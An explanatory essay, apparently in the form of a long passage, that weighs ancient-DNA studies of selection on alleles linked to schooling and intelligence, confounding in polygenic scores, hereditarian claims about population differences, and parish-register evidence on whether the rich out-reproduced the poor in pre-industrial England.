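The correction for genetic similarity deals with ancestry in the ancient samples, but the GWAS can also introduce errors. Suppose families in one part of Britain get more schooling because the schools there are better, and also have slightly more steppe ancestry than people elsewhere. A GWAS might then make alleles common among steppe herders appear to increase schooling. If those alleles became more common in Europe over time, the genetic score for schooling would rise even though none of them affected education.

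Akbari and colleagues tested for this in two ways, and they report both tests for years of schooling, which had the largest GWAS, but not for intelligence test scores. The two traits are genetically correlated, so support for one is indirect support for the other.

The first check took the effect of each allele from a GWAS of East Asians. Ancestry differences within East Asia are unrelated to those among ancient Europeans, so errors in an East Asian GWAS should not correlate with European population history. The rise in the schooling score remained, with P values of 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.9 × 10⁻¹² on the three tests. After correction for testing 31 traits, only schooling passed all three. East Asian GWAS are usually smaller than European ones, and some alleles have different effects in the two populations or are inherited with different nearby variants, all of which should have made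 the rise harder to detect.

This is strong evidence that the result is not an artefact of European population structure. It does not show how the alleles affect schooling, because an ordinary GWAS, whether in Taiwan, Korea or Britain, mixes the effects of people's own genes with those of the homes their parents raised them in.

The second check addresses that problem by using families. Each parent passes on a random half of their alleles, so researchers can compare the alleles a child received with those the parents did not pass on. The difference gives the *direct genetic effect*, the effect of a person's own DNA, which ancestry and upbringing cannot distort in the usual way. With these estimates, the P values for schooling were 0.027, 0.015 and 0.029.

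All three p-values are below the conventional limit of 0.05, but well above 0.0015, the limit after correcting for the 34 traits examined. The three tests also use the same data and usually agree, so they are weaker evidence than three separate results would be. But the team had singled out schooling because of its large GWAS, so the result wasn't simply picked as the strongest of 34, and no other trait got below 0.05 on all three tests. The family studies were small, typically with about 13,000 people. The check weakly supports a rise in alleles that directly affect schooling, and a larger family study could still overturn that finding.

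The team also tested the alleles that parents had not passed on, which can affect a child only through the parents' behaviour and the home. Two of the three tests showed no significant effect (P = 0.92 and 0.95), but the third did (P = 0.009). One positive result out of three is weak evidence that some of the selected alleles work through upbringing.

### What other studies found

Kuijpers, Domínguez-Andrés and colleagues had reported a similar rise from fewer genomes. Their 2022 paper, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, compared 827 ancient Europeans with 250 living ones. Genetic scores for schooling and intelligence stayed level or fell slightly before farming and rose afterwards. Most of the rise came in two jumps, between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers, and between later ancient people and living Europeans.

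Both jumps have obvious alternative explanations. The first came when farmers from the Near East largely replaced Europe's hunter-gatherers, and the study doesn't describe correcting its scores for ancestry. The second coincides with the change from damaged ancient DNA to good modern DNA, which Kuijpers and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of it. They did find that the alleles linked to schooling differed more between periods than similar alleles chosen at random. Migration alone would not necessarily produce that result, but errors in the GWAS could, for the reasons that led Akbari's team to use East Asian data.

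In *Evolutionary Trends of Polygenic Scores in European Populations*, two independent scholars, Piffer and Kirkegaard (2024), tried to correct for ancestry by estimating how much of each person's ancestry came from five source populations. They used 2,625 ancient genomes. Before the correction, scores rose by 0.14 SD per thousand years for schooling and 0.084 SD for intelligence. Their often-quoted average of 0.12, which implies a gain of 1.2 SD in ten thousand years, comes from these uncorrected figures. Allowing for ancestry cut the effect of date on scores by more than half for schooling and by nearly half for intelligence. Applying the same reductions to the rates gives roughly 0.6 SD and 0.45 SD over ten thousand years, fairly close to Akbari's results. Like Akbari's team, they found no trend in alleles linked to brain size after allowing for ancestry.

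The two studies disagree about timing. Piffer and Kirkegaard found that the intelligence score rose by 0.31 SD between the Middle Ages and today, and two schooling scores by 0.4 to 0.5 SD. They think this supports a mild version of Gregory Clark's theory. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on these alleles had faded by that period.

Akbari's dating is more reliable. The medieval comparison is between ancient and modern DNA and, unlike the long-run trend, is not adjusted for ancestry. Its height results suggest that this is a serious problem. The height score rises by 1.35 SD between imperial Roman and medieval samples, then falls by 0.77 SD between medieval and living people. Selection could hardly have raised and then lowered height so fast. More likely, the skeletons came from different places, and Piffer and Kirkegaard say that their medieval sample has more northern Europeans.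 The problem remains when the comparison is restricted to Britain, where the intelligence score rises by 0.39 SD but the height score falls by 0.48 SD.

*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* proposes that selection kept the language alleles at intermediate frequencies because they also go with larger heads at birth and more complications in labour. This would explain why, as mentioned earlier, the paper's score for the regions tied to language stayed flat (P = 0.71) while its general cognitive score rose (P = 2.1 × 10⁻¹²).

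The flat line is weak evidence for this, because selection shifts a score built from few variants much less than one built from many. The language regions contribute only 1,763 variants, compared with about 300,000 for the rest of the score. If every variant had a similar effect and selection had acted on all of them alike, the shift in standard deviations would be proportional to the square root of the number of variants. The language part would then have risen about one-thirteenth as fast as the rest, too slowly for the study to detect. The flat line would be stronger evidence if the language variants had unusually large effects. The paper estimates that they do, but mainly from tests of 350 children, and the effects in its larger samples were modest.

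There is less evidence from outside West Eurasia. Barton, Rohland and colleagues, in *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, tested about seven million variants in 1,862 ancient people from eastern Eurasia. According to Hawks, they used the same method as Akbari and found 40 variants under selection. Their sample was about an eighth the size of Akbari's, so the shorter list does not mean that selection was weaker in the east. With so few genomes, the method is better at detecting strong selection on single alleles than the small changes across many variants that make up a test-score trend.

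Colbran and colleagues also tested 33 traits in their worldwide data for selection on many variants at once. All were physical traits or diseases. The closest to cognition was Alzheimer's disease, and none was schooling, income or performance on a cognitive test. Their study therefore neither supports nor contradicts a rise in alleles linked to higher test scores.

Two studies disagree about selection on waist-to-hip ratio, which affects how far to trust this kind of method. Colbran and colleagues found that the alleles behind women's waist-to-hip ratio had changed less than ancestry alone would predict in every region, including Europe, and inferred that selection had held the trait close to a middle value. Akbari and colleagues found that alleles for a higher ratio had steadily declined in West Eurasia, by 0.76 SD in ten thousand years. This decline is as large as the change in the test-score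 alleles and looks just as certain statistically. The two teams used different sets of variants, and Colbran's result was specific to women, so both could be partly right. But since two careful methods give such different histories for an easily measured trait, the test-score result is probably less certain than its standard error suggests.

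## Do today's genetic scores tell us how ancient people thought?

Height used to be the best-documented case of selection acting on thousands of variants at once. From 2012, several teams reported that alleles for tallness were more common in northern Europe than in the south, by more than migration and drift could explain. In 2019 two groups repeated the work with better data, and most of the evidence disappeared. The genetic scores for test performance and schooling come from the same kind of study, so the same problem could affect them.

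The earlier papers mostly took their estimates from GIANT, a consortium that had pooled 79 GWAS with 253,288 people of European ancestry. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) and *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) instead used the UK Biobank, which is larger and whose members have much more similar ancestry. Berg's team lists nine earlier papers that reported strong evidence of selection on height, but found weak evidence or none with the new data. In one of the Sohail team's tests, the P value for differences among European populations rose from 10⁻²²⁰ with GIANT to 5 × 10⁻⁷ with the UK Biobank, and the evidence disappeared when the team used estimates from siblings. Some members of each team had published work that these papers corrected.

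Sibling studies should have caught the mistake sooner, since brothers and sisters have the same ancestry. But one study of about 17,500 sibling pairs had seemed to confirm the selection. A programming bug had left population structure in the estimates it released, and the corrected estimates did not support the selection.

### How tiny errors add up

Surprisingly, the two sources of data matched almost perfectly on height. Sohail and colleagues put the genetic correlation between them at 0.94. The errors in GIANT were too small to matter for any single allele, and became serious only when researchers added them up across thousands of alleles.

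Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg (2019), in *Why structure matters*, use chopsticks to explain the basic problem. East Asians are better with them than most other people because they grew up using them. A GWAS that mixed East Asians with everyone else would link the skill to any allele that is more common in East Asia, even one that has no effect on it.

Researchers correct for ancestry, but some error can remain. Suppose northern Europeans are 2 cm taller than southerners only because they eat better, and the correction removes all but 2 mm of this difference. In a study with equal numbers from each region, an allele that has no effect on height but a frequency of 52 per cent in the north and 48 per cent in the south will appear to add 0.08 mm per copy. With a sample the size of GIANT's, the random error on that estimate is about 0.18 mm, so nobody could tell that the effect was false.

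In a score built from 10,000 such alleles, the average northerner carries 0.08 more copies of each one that seems to add height, which raises the northern score by 0.0064 mm per allele. Alleles that are more common in the south seem to reduce height, so they widen the gap too. Together, the alleles make northerners look genetically 6.4 cm taller, more than three times the real height difference, none of which was genetic. The random error for each allele is larger than this bias, but random errors point in both directions and add up to only 1 or 2 mm.

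Sohail and colleagues found signs of this bias. Alleles more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to appear to increase height in GIANT, but not in the UK Biobank. The same bias can create a false trend over time, because migration changed the ancestry of Europeans.

Selection on height may still have been real, but much weaker than GIANT's data suggested. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* compares alleles' links to height with a measure of which alleles have spread in the last 2,000 years. The correlation was 0.012 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020) when the links to height were estimated from siblings, compared with 0.078 when they came from GIANT.

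Akbari's team knew all this, and Reich had worked on Sohail's paper. Their correction for ancestry and their check with East Asian data both address this kind of error. The height episode therefore casts less doubt on the trend they found within West Eurasia than on any direct comparison of average scores between peoples.

### Homes, distance and tobacco

An ordinary GWAS also picks up effects of the home that parents provide. Suppose an allele makes adults more likely to read to their children, and each copy a parent carries adds a week to the child's schooling, whether or not the child inherits it. Suppose each copy the child carries adds another week, by making the child more attentive. In a GWAS, each copy in a child will then go with two extra weeks of schooling, and half of that is an effect of the parents' behaviour. Parents can only affect schooling where there are schools, so we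 may learn nothing about a Neolithic village from that half.

Scores also predict less well for people genetically distant from those in the GWAS. Sohail and colleagues consider it already clear that scores built on Europeans do not carry over to populations worldwide. One reason is that many variants in a score have no effect themselves but sit near one that does. If the two are 50,000 DNA letters apart, the swapping of DNA between chromosomes separates them about once in 2,000 transmissions. Over the 345 generations since 8000 BC, this has happened at least once on roughly one line of descent in six. Some alleles that affected ancient people have also died out, so no study of living people can include them. *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics* notes that most difficulties in detecting this kind of selection also arise in living populations, but that many are worse with ancient genomes.

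Two populations can have different average scores even when they have the same average height, memory or other trait. *Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection* (Yair and Coop, 2022) considers populations in which selection favours the same middle value of a trait. Different alleles become rare or universal in each population, so a score built in one misses much of the variation in the other.

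Finally, an allele's effect depends on how people live. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can hide, expose or reverse a genetic effect, and that most studies miss this because they sample rich, industrialised, Western societies. For example, an allele that makes children restless might shorten their schooling but help them as herders.

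The clearest case is the genetic score for smoking, which fell by 0.68 SD over ten thousand years, even though nobody in West Eurasia had tobacco for more than nine thousand of them. The change in the alleles may well be real, but selection must have acted on some effect of those alleles other than smoking. The same could be true of the alleles associated with schooling and test scores.

### What was selection acting on?

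Reich told Dwarkesh Patel that the schooling score is correlated with surprising things, including the age at which women have their first child, body weight and walking pace. He suggested that one general tendency, something like self-control or a willingness to put things off, might influence them all. People with more of it might stay in school, delay having children and keep their weight down. The tendency could have been an advantage at some times in the past and a drawback at others.

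Reich also offered a more biological version. Parents can have many children and invest little in each, or have few and invest a lot. Having many may leave more descendants when food is plentiful, and having few may leave more in harder times. On this view, the alleles now linked to schooling would have spread whenever parents left more descendants by having fewer children and doing more for them. This would explain why selection on these alleles could change direction, but Reich was guessing, and ancient DNA does not show how parents treated their children.

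Patel asked why evolution had not already pushed intelligence as high as it could go, since it seems useful everywhere. Reich replied that few societies have prized it as much as ours, and that the Bible and Homer praise strength, courage, piety and beauty instead. But Odysseus is famous for his cunning, and the book of Proverbs is largely about wisdom. What ancient writers admired is also poor evidence of who left more children.

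Other researchers had split the genetic influences on schooling into a cognitive part, which also affects performance on cognitive tests, and a non-cognitive part, which covers everything else that keeps people in education. Akbari and colleagues tried to find out which part selection had favoured. Alleles for both parts had become more common, and the difference between them was not significant on any of the three statistical tests. Selection may therefore have favoured reasoning ability, persistence, or both.

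The alleles linked to test scores, income and schooling also overlap heavily with those that protect against obesity and diabetes. Selection on body fat probably didn't produce the whole trend by itself. If the genetic correlation between body fat and test scores is about −0.3, the fall of 1.04 SD in the body-fat score would have raised the genetic score for test performance by about 0.3 SD, less than half of the 0.74 SD rise that Akbari and colleagues found. The correlation would have to be about −0.7 to explain the whole rise. But selection could have acted on several overlapping traits at once. Akbari and colleagues add that some of the overlap may be an illusion. If educated people tend to marry slim people, for instance, their children inherit alleles for both traits, and the two will look genetically linked even if no allele affects both.

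The income score rose by 1.12 SD, 0.38 SD more than the test score. That difference is a little over two standard errors, if the errors in the two estimates are independent. If selection had acted on test-taking ability and changed the other traits only as a side effect, we would expect the test score to have risen most. This is weak evidence, because the scores differ in accuracy and a less accurate score moves less under the same selection. The pattern fits selection on something like planning at least as well as selection on intelligence.

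### From a score to IQ points

When Reich described the rise as about one standard deviation, Patel took it to mean that the median person had moved to the 85th percentile. That is true of the genetic score but not of intelligence, because the score predicts test results poorly.

How many IQ points would a rise of 0.74 SD represent? The answer depends on two further numbers, and the ones used here are assumptions for the sake of illustration. Suppose the score explains 8 per cent of the variation in test results. Its correlation with them, R, is then the square root of 0.08, or 0.28. Suppose also that the heritability of test results, h², is 0.5, so h is 0.71. There are three ways to do the conversion:

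| Multiply 0.74 SD by | Rise in IQ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| R = 0.28 | about 3 points | Only the genetic influences captured by the score changed |
| h = 0.71 | about 8 points | All genetic influences, captured or not, shifted by 0.74 of their own SD |
| h²/R = 1.77 | about 20 points | Selection acted on the whole genetic basis of test performance, and the score detects only part of the change |

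The first is an ordinary prediction. Among living people, a genetic score one SD higher is associated with test performance 0.28 SD higher, or about 4 IQ points, so a difference of 0.74 SD in the score corresponds to about 3 points.

The second treats the score as a fair sample of all the alleles that affect test performance. With a heritability of 0.5, one SD of total genetic influence is 0.71 × 15, or 10.6 points, so 0.74 SD is about 8 points.

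The third treats the score as a noisy measure of the total genetic influence. The correlation between the two is R/h, or 0.4. If selection raised the total by one SD, the score would rise by only 0.4 SD, so a rise of 0.74 SD in the score would mean a rise of 1.85 SD in the total, or about 20 points. Awkwardly, the formula gives a larger answer when the score is less predictive. If the score explained 4 per cent of the variation instead of 8, the same shift would convert to 28 points.

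Confounding affects all three figures. If half of the score's predictive power comes from upbringing or population structure, the alleles would account for about 1.5 points instead of 3. The other two figures depend on heritability, and estimates based on family resemblance can be too high. If heritability is 0.2, the 8 points fall to 5 and the 20 fall to 8.

Selection on another trait would weaken the inference even more. If selection favoured planning, the alleles that became more common were those that affect planning. We would have no reason to think that the other genetic influences on test performance had changed with them, so the second and third figures would be unsupported. The 3 points might still be a fair guess at how people with those alleles would do on a British test today, perhaps because they concentrate for longer, but it would not show that their ancestors had become better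 at reasoning.

All three figures also assume that alleles had the same effects in 8000 BC as in modern Britain, and that everyone grew up in similar conditions. The first figure depends on the fewest assumptions, so a rise of a few points is easier to defend than one of 20. Even a rise of 8 points would be smaller than the non-genetic rise in test scores over two decades of the twentieth century.

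### The hunter-gatherers' score

Reich also told Patel that the average predicted test score of Europe's hunter-gatherers was three SD below that of people today. The first farmers' average was about the same as today's, and the steppe herders' average was lower than the farmers'. Reich attributed these jumps to migration and said they did not prove selection. The rise of 0.74 SD is a different kind of figure because it describes change after allowing for ancestry.

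If we treat the three SD as a measurement of ability, the results are hard to believe. The three conversions would put hunter-gatherers about 13, 32 and 80 IQ points below modern people. The last would mean an average IQ of 20, which today indicates profound disability. These people hunted large animals, made complex tools and raised children through northern winters. Patel pointed out how much they had to know to find and process food, build shelters and make fire. Reich answered that data are valuable because they can contradict what we expect. But the data here are allele frequencies, and nobody has tested whether the score predicts anything about how a hunter-gatherer thinks.

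Migration explains why Europe's average score jumped when farmers arrived, but not why the two peoples had such different scores. Some difference would arise by chance, through genetic drift. Reich wrote in a 2018 article that the four ancient populations behind today's Europeans were as different from one another as Europeans and East Asians are now (quoted in Eric Turkheimer's *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*, 2026). Between groups that far apart, drift would typically produce a difference of about two-thirds of an SD in a score like this. The gap was three SD, which is far too much for drift alone, so either selection had already separated the two peoples or the score is biased against one of them.

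Results for height give good reason to suspect bias. Sohail and colleagues found that the height score of ancient hunter-gatherers changed when they switched from GIANT to the UK Biobank, even when they used only the best-established variants. They called this troubling because living Europeans vary in how much hunter-gatherer ancestry they have. A GWAS could wrongly link steppe alleles to more schooling, or hunter-gatherer alleles to less. Living people differ only a little in how many hunter-gatherer alleles they carry, so the error would hardly affect their scores. Ancient hunter-gatherers carried far more of these alleles, so their average score could be much too low.

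### Can the scores rank living populations?

Hereditarians, who think genes explain much of the difference in average test scores between racial groups, take such figures at face value. Soon after Akbari's team posted an early version of their results in 2024, Kirkegaard wrote that "the hunter-gatherers were apparently much duller than the farmers", according to *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026). Others apply the same reasoning to living people. *Divergent Selection on Height and Cognitive Ability* (2021) reports that the average genetic scores for schooling of populations worldwide correlate at about 0.9 with their average IQs, and suggests that climate drove the differences.

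Populations lived apart for tens of thousands of years in different conditions, and selection is now known to have changed alleles linked to test scores in at least one region. Hereditarians say it would be surprising if selection had changed them equally everywhere. In *The Strange, Secret, Open Triumph of Race Science*, Richard Hanania also cites a 1987 poll of intelligence experts on the gap between black and white Americans, in which 45 per cent thought that genes and environment both contributed and 15 per cent thought the cause was purely environmental. The poll was taken long before anyone could study the question with DNA.

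Small differences at many places in the genome can add up, as the statistician A. W. F. Edwards pointed out and the arithmetic of polygenic traits confirms. This weakens one traditional reply, which relies on the geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1972 finding that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within populations and only about 6 per cent between races. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* concedes this and argues that the better answer comes from statistical genetics.

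Turkheimer objects that Hanania has no method for telling which differences are genetic. People in North Korea behave very differently from people in the Dominican Republic, and nobody thinks that genes explain all of it. Differences between populations in both DNA and behaviour do not show that one causes the other, or which group any genetic difference would favour. Reich thinks average genetic differences between populations are likely, while Turkheimer is less sure that they will ever explain differences in behaviour. But in the same 2018 article, Reich wrote that whatever people currently believe about such differences is "most likely wrong", and condemned those who claim that these differences match racist stereotypes.

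The correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks. Height scores also matched a real difference between northern and southern Europeans, and that match turned out to be mostly an artefact. The populations also aren't independent, because those on the same continent share most of their ancestry. If they fall into three clusters, a score that had drifted at random would put the clusters in the "right" order one time in six, which could produce a very high correlation.

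The geneticist Kevin Bird tested the hereditarian claim directly in 2021 by looking for signs that selection had pushed Africans and Europeans apart in their genetic scores for schooling. Scores from an ordinary GWAS seemed to show such selection, but scores from a study of siblings did not. One would expect this pattern if the ordinary scores were biased, as they had been for height. *Not so Fst* (Bird 2025) defends this work against Piffer, who had argued since 2015 that genetic scores for schooling explain national differences in IQ. According to Bird, Piffer's own analysis of sibling data also found no evidence of selection.

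Sibling studies are smaller, so they could miss a modest amount of selection. Bird's concern was different: the sibling scores might still contain some bias, as another paper had suggested at around the same time. Bird therefore added a second test that is almost free of such bias, and found that variants linked to schooling did not differ more between the two groups than similar variants with no such link. But Bird acknowledges that this test is weaker when selection is spread over many variants. As calculated earlier, a trait can shift by a whole SD while each allele changes by half a percentage point.

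Bird also estimated how much of the gap in average test scores genes could explain if selection had played no part. The estimate uses F_ST, a measure of how far populations have diverged, from 0 for identical populations to 1 for completely different ones. If the whole gap were genetic, F_ST for variants linked to schooling should be about 0.6, but Bird measured 0.11. In this kind of model, the variation between groups is proportional to F_ST/(1 − F_ST), which is 1.5 when F_ST is 0.6 and 0.12 when it is 0.11. Genes would therefore explain about 8 per cent (0.12/1.5) of the variation between groups, in line with Bird's upper limit of roughly 10 per cent.

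That limit holds only if selection did not drive the groups apart, so it cannot be used as evidence that selection didn't. The comparison of ordinary and sibling scores is more important, because it removes the main genetic evidence that the populations differ in ability, though it does not prove that they are genetically equal.

The rise that Akbari and colleagues found does not provide the evidence needed to rank peoples. Their method looks for alleles that became more common among people of similar ancestry, and deliberately sets aside differences between peoples. Their study also covers only West Eurasia, and other regions could have had a smaller, equal or larger rise. Too few ancient genomes exist from Africa for anyone to check.

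## Did the rich out-reproduce the poor in England before 1800?

Geneticists can tell from ancient DNA which alleles spread, but not which people had more children. English wills and parish registers provide some of that information from the sixteenth century onwards. Gregory Clark used wills to argue that the rich had about twice as many surviving children as the poor. Researchers who checked the registers agree that richer couples had more children around 1600, but they found a smaller gap, which later disappeared. One team thinks the middle ranks had the most children.

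### A world with little room to grow

Clark starts from the economist Thomas Malthus's account of societies that depend on a fixed amount of land. When a new crop raises output, people can feed more children and the population grows. Each person then has less land to work, and income falls back towards its old level. Galor and Moav (2002), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, give the example of Ireland, where the potato greatly increased the population from the seventeenth century but did not raise living standards.

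Women in pre-industrial England had about five children on average. If a population is not growing, only two of the five, on average, survive to replace their parents. Some couples can then raise four only if others raise fewer than two, and over time the descendants of the first group replace those of the second. England's population was growing by about 21 per cent per generation around 1620, so one family could grow without another shrinking. But selection depends on each family's share of the population, and a family increased its share only by growing faster than average.

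### Clark's wills

In *Survival of the Richest* (2006), Clark and Hamilton studied wills that Englishmen left between 1585 and 1638. In *Malthus and Darwin*, a chapter of *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark reported results from 2,731 wills with information about children. Men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while men who left £1,000 or more had over four. Wealth predicted the number of children much better than social rank or literacy.

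Clark has good evidence that poor men did not commonly leave children out of their wills for lack of anything to give them. Fathers were more likely to omit daughters than sons, because married daughters had already received their share as a dowry. John Hynson of Fordham, for example, left £30 to each of his two unmarried daughters and ten shillings to each of three married ones, whom he did not name. If omissions had been common, sons would greatly outnumber daughters in the wills, but there were 1.04 sons for each daughter, close to the 1.03 expected from death rates. Clark also counted only whether a man named any child at all, since even a poor father was unlikely to leave out all his children, and the link with wealth was just as strong.

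Clark inferred that the children of the rich moved down in society. In Suffolk, by his estimate, men worth £500 or more made up 7.9 per cent of one generation, and their sons made up 13.1 per cent of the next. Wealth per person was probably not growing, so only about 8 per cent of the sons' generation could be that rich. Even if nobody rose from below, about two in five of these sons had to end up in a lower class than their fathers. Merchants' sons became petty traders, and large landowners' sons became smallholders.

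The Suffolk estimate relies on Clark's assumption that the 61 per cent of men who left no will had as many sons as the poorest men who did, 0.96 each. Population growth limits how wrong this assumption can be. Clark's figures imply that the population grew by 18 per cent in a generation, compared with 21 per cent nationally, and the men without wills would need only 1.01 sons each to match the national rate. This check works only if Suffolk grew at about the national rate and the wills accurately record how many sons the other men had.

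A reproductive advantage that lasted only one generation would not have changed the population much. Clark found that the children of the two richest groups had about 50 per cent more children of their own than the children of the poorest. They had inherited only part of their parents' advantage, since the whole of it would have given them nearly twice as many. Rich fathers also tended to have rich sons, though Clark had only 72 pairs of wills to test this.

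### The Middle Ages, the nobility and Asia

Clark thinks the rich had been out-reproducing the poor since at least 1250, but the medieval evidence is indirect. When a tenant of the Crown died, royal officials recorded the eldest surviving son, or all the daughters if there was no son. Clark used how often there was an heir to estimate that these mostly wealthy men had about 1.8 surviving sons when the population was stable or growing, nearly double the average. In the manor of Halesowen, all 40 of the families with the most land in 1270–82 had descendants holding land there in 1348, compared with 25 of the 70 families with the least. The other poor families may have died out, moved away or stopped appearing in the court rolls.

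Unlike other rich families, those of kings and dukes barely replaced themselves between 1480 and 1679, partly because many of the men died violently. Clark contrasts them with the Yanomamo of the Amazon, among whom men over 40 who had killed someone averaged seven children and other men about four. He acknowledges that these figures leave out men who died trying to kill. In his view, settled farming societies like England rewarded people who grew rich peacefully.

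The case that this pattern was special to England is weak. Clark called the pattern unusual in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the British genetically capitalist?* (2007). In *A Farewell to Alms*, he used records of the Qing imperial family and the samurai to argue that the rich had a smaller reproductive advantage in China and Japan. But these groups were hereditary elites, more like English dukes, who also reproduced poorly, than like the farmers and merchants who left the wills. Surveys of villages in Austria and southern Germany from the seventeenth to the nineteenth centuries also show that higher-status villagers had more surviving children.

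### The parish registers

Boberg-Fazlic, Sharp and Weisdorf (2011), in *Survival of the Richest?*, tested Clark's claim with baptism, marriage and burial registers from 26 parishes across England. Historians at Cambridge had linked the entries into families. The registers sometimes give a man's occupation but not his wealth. The researchers counted the children who survived to age 15 for 9,925 fathers with a known occupation and date of death.

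The table compares gentry, merchants and professionals with labourers, servants and husbandmen (small farmers). The dates are for the marriage or, where that date is missing, the first child's birth.

| Period | Extra surviving children in the richer group |
|---|---|
| Before 1575 | 1.8 |
| 1575–1624 | 1.3 |
| 1625–1674 | 0.8 |
| 1675–1724 | 0.0 |
| 1725–1774 | 0.0 |
| 1775–1824 | −0.6 |

The first figure comes from only 357 fathers, but the decline is clear. In the early periods, richer men's wives married two to three years younger and had their children closer together. "Survival of the richest" is a slightly misleading name for this, because rich couples were not much better at keeping their children alive. The gap in births was almost the same as the gap in surviving children.

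The gap is also smaller than the 100 per cent found in the wills. Before 1750, merchants and professionals averaged 3.2 surviving children and labourers averaged 2.6, a difference of 23 per cent. Part of the reason may be that occupation is a poor guide to wealth. One carpenter might own a building business while another owned nothing, so comparing occupations blurs the difference between rich and poor.

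But the wills may also exaggerate the gap. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2018), in *Decessit sine prole*, point out that few poor men left wills, and those who did may not have been typical. Where a will didn't record all of a man's property, researchers had to estimate the rest. Most of the wills come from south-eastern England, far from the later centres of industry in the north-west and the West Midlands. A man who died at 60 had also had more time to save money and have children than one who died at 30, so a comparison that ignores age will overstate the importance of wealth.

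Both kinds of record miss many of the rich who moved to cities. The 177 Londoners in Clark's sample averaged 1.96 surviving children, too few to replace themselves, compared with 2.92 for men in the countryside. The parish registers do not cover London, and after about 1750 they contain fewer and fewer merchants and professionals, probably because these people were moving to towns. This may be why the registers show the advantage of the rich ending by about 1700, while a later and larger collection of wills shows it lasting until about 1780. If the earlier date is right, selection in favour of the rich stopped about two generations before Britain began to industrialise.

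Boberg-Fazlic and her colleagues also traced 1,396 sons born before 1750. Half the sons of merchants and professionals left their fathers' class, most of them for a lower one, as Clark had inferred. But the lower classes were so large that only 5 to 10 per cent of the men in each had a father from the top two groups. About half of the merchants and professionals had come from lower groups.

Such small flows could still mix the classes and spread the descendants of the rich widely, without the rich replacing the poor. If 5 per cent of labourers in every generation had a father from the top two groups, after ten generations about 40 per cent would have at least one such man in their direct male line.

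### Counting the unmarried and childless

The parish study compared fathers, so it left out people who never had children. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2019), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-industrial England*, used the same registers to estimate four numbers for each class:

surviving children per woman = share of women who marry × share of couples who have children × births per mother × share of children who reach 15

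| Class | Women who marry | Couples with children | Births per mother | Children who reach 15 | Surviving children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers and servants | 80% | 92% | 3.9 | 75% | 2.17 |
| Traders, such as innkeepers and butchers | 75% | 91% | 4.5 | 74% | 2.29 |
| Farmers | 84% | 87% | 4.1 | 75% | 2.26 |
| Merchants, professionals and gentry | 70% | 87% | 4.6 | 74% | 2.05 |

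Mothers in the richest class had the most births, but three in ten women from that class never married. If women in every class had married and remained childless at the average rates, the richest would have had 2.27 surviving children each and labourers 1.98. At the actual rates, labourers had more surviving children than the richest, and traders and farmers had more than either. De la Croix and his colleagues found a similar pattern for men. They calculate that if everyone had stayed in their parents' class, the middle ranks would have grown from about 14 to 24 per cent of the population in ten generations.

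The evidence that the middle ranks did best is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Their lead of 0.23 of a child over the richest class is probably real (P = 0.04 on a one-sided test), but their lead of 0.14 over the lower classes could easily be chance (P = 0.11). The marriage rates come from women whose baptism and burial appear in the same parish's registers, and only 366 of these 9,007 women are known to have had fathers in the richest class. The sample includes women who stayed single at home but misses those who left to marry elsewhere. Daughters of all classes left their parishes at similar rates, but the team could not check whether those who left were equally likely to marry regardless of class.

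The study also combines marriages from almost three centuries. Boberg-Fazlic and her colleagues found that the rich out-reproduced the poor before 1675 but fell behind them after 1775, so an average over the whole period could hide a large early advantage. De la Croix's team got similar results without the marriages after 1780, but the remaining marriages still include about a century in which Boberg-Fazlic's team had found no gap. Clark's main comparison already included bachelors who left wills, so the criticism about leaving out the unmarried applies more to the first parish study than to him. Still, his wills would include few poor bachelors, and they don't show how many rich men's daughters stayed single.

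It seems safe to conclude that richer couples had more surviving children than poorer ones in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, since two quite different kinds of record show this. It is much more doubtful that they had twice as many throughout the period from 1250 to 1800.

### Could having fewer children leave more descendants?

Oded Galor and Omer Moav had proposed a different kind of selection in 2002, five years before Clark's book. In their model, parents differ in how much they care about the "quality" of each child, by which economists mean what they invest in the child's food, care and training. Children inherit this preference. Most people at first are of a "quantity" type, and a small minority are of a "quality" type that invests more in each child. The model then works in four steps:

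1. Children of the quality type earn more when they grow up.
2. In a Malthusian economy, people with higher incomes raise more children, so the quality type slowly becomes more common.
3. As more people have skills, technology improves faster.
4. Faster change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them more. Population growth stops absorbing the gains in output, and incomes keep rising.

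Parents who have fewer children and spend more on each can end up with more descendants. A couple with four children who each raise two will have eight grandchildren, while a couple with three better-fed and better-trained children who each raise three will have nine. If the quality type leaves only 5 per cent more descendants than the quantity type in each generation, it grows from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 94 generations, or 2,700 years.

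Collins (2011) points out in *Natural selection and economic growth* that Clark never turned his theory into a formal model. Galor and Moav's model states each step exactly, but it shows only that such a process could happen. Galor and Moav say that earlier bursts of invention did not lead to lasting growth because the quality type was not yet common enough. Nobody has measured how common it was at any date, so the same explanation would have worked if industry had begun in 1400 or 2000. Brown University's *New theory explains economic growth in terms of evolutionary biology* (2002) describes the preference as a "genetic predisposition", but the model's arithmetic is the same if children learn it from their parents.

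De la Croix and his colleagues think their results fit this model better than they fit Clark's theory, because families in the middle ranks were the most likely to invest in training such as apprenticeships. Galor and Klemp (2019), in *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity*, tested one part of the model more directly, using family records of nearly half a million people in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. To measure how easily couples had children, regardless of how many they wanted, they used the time between marriage and first birth, which depends partly on biology and luck.

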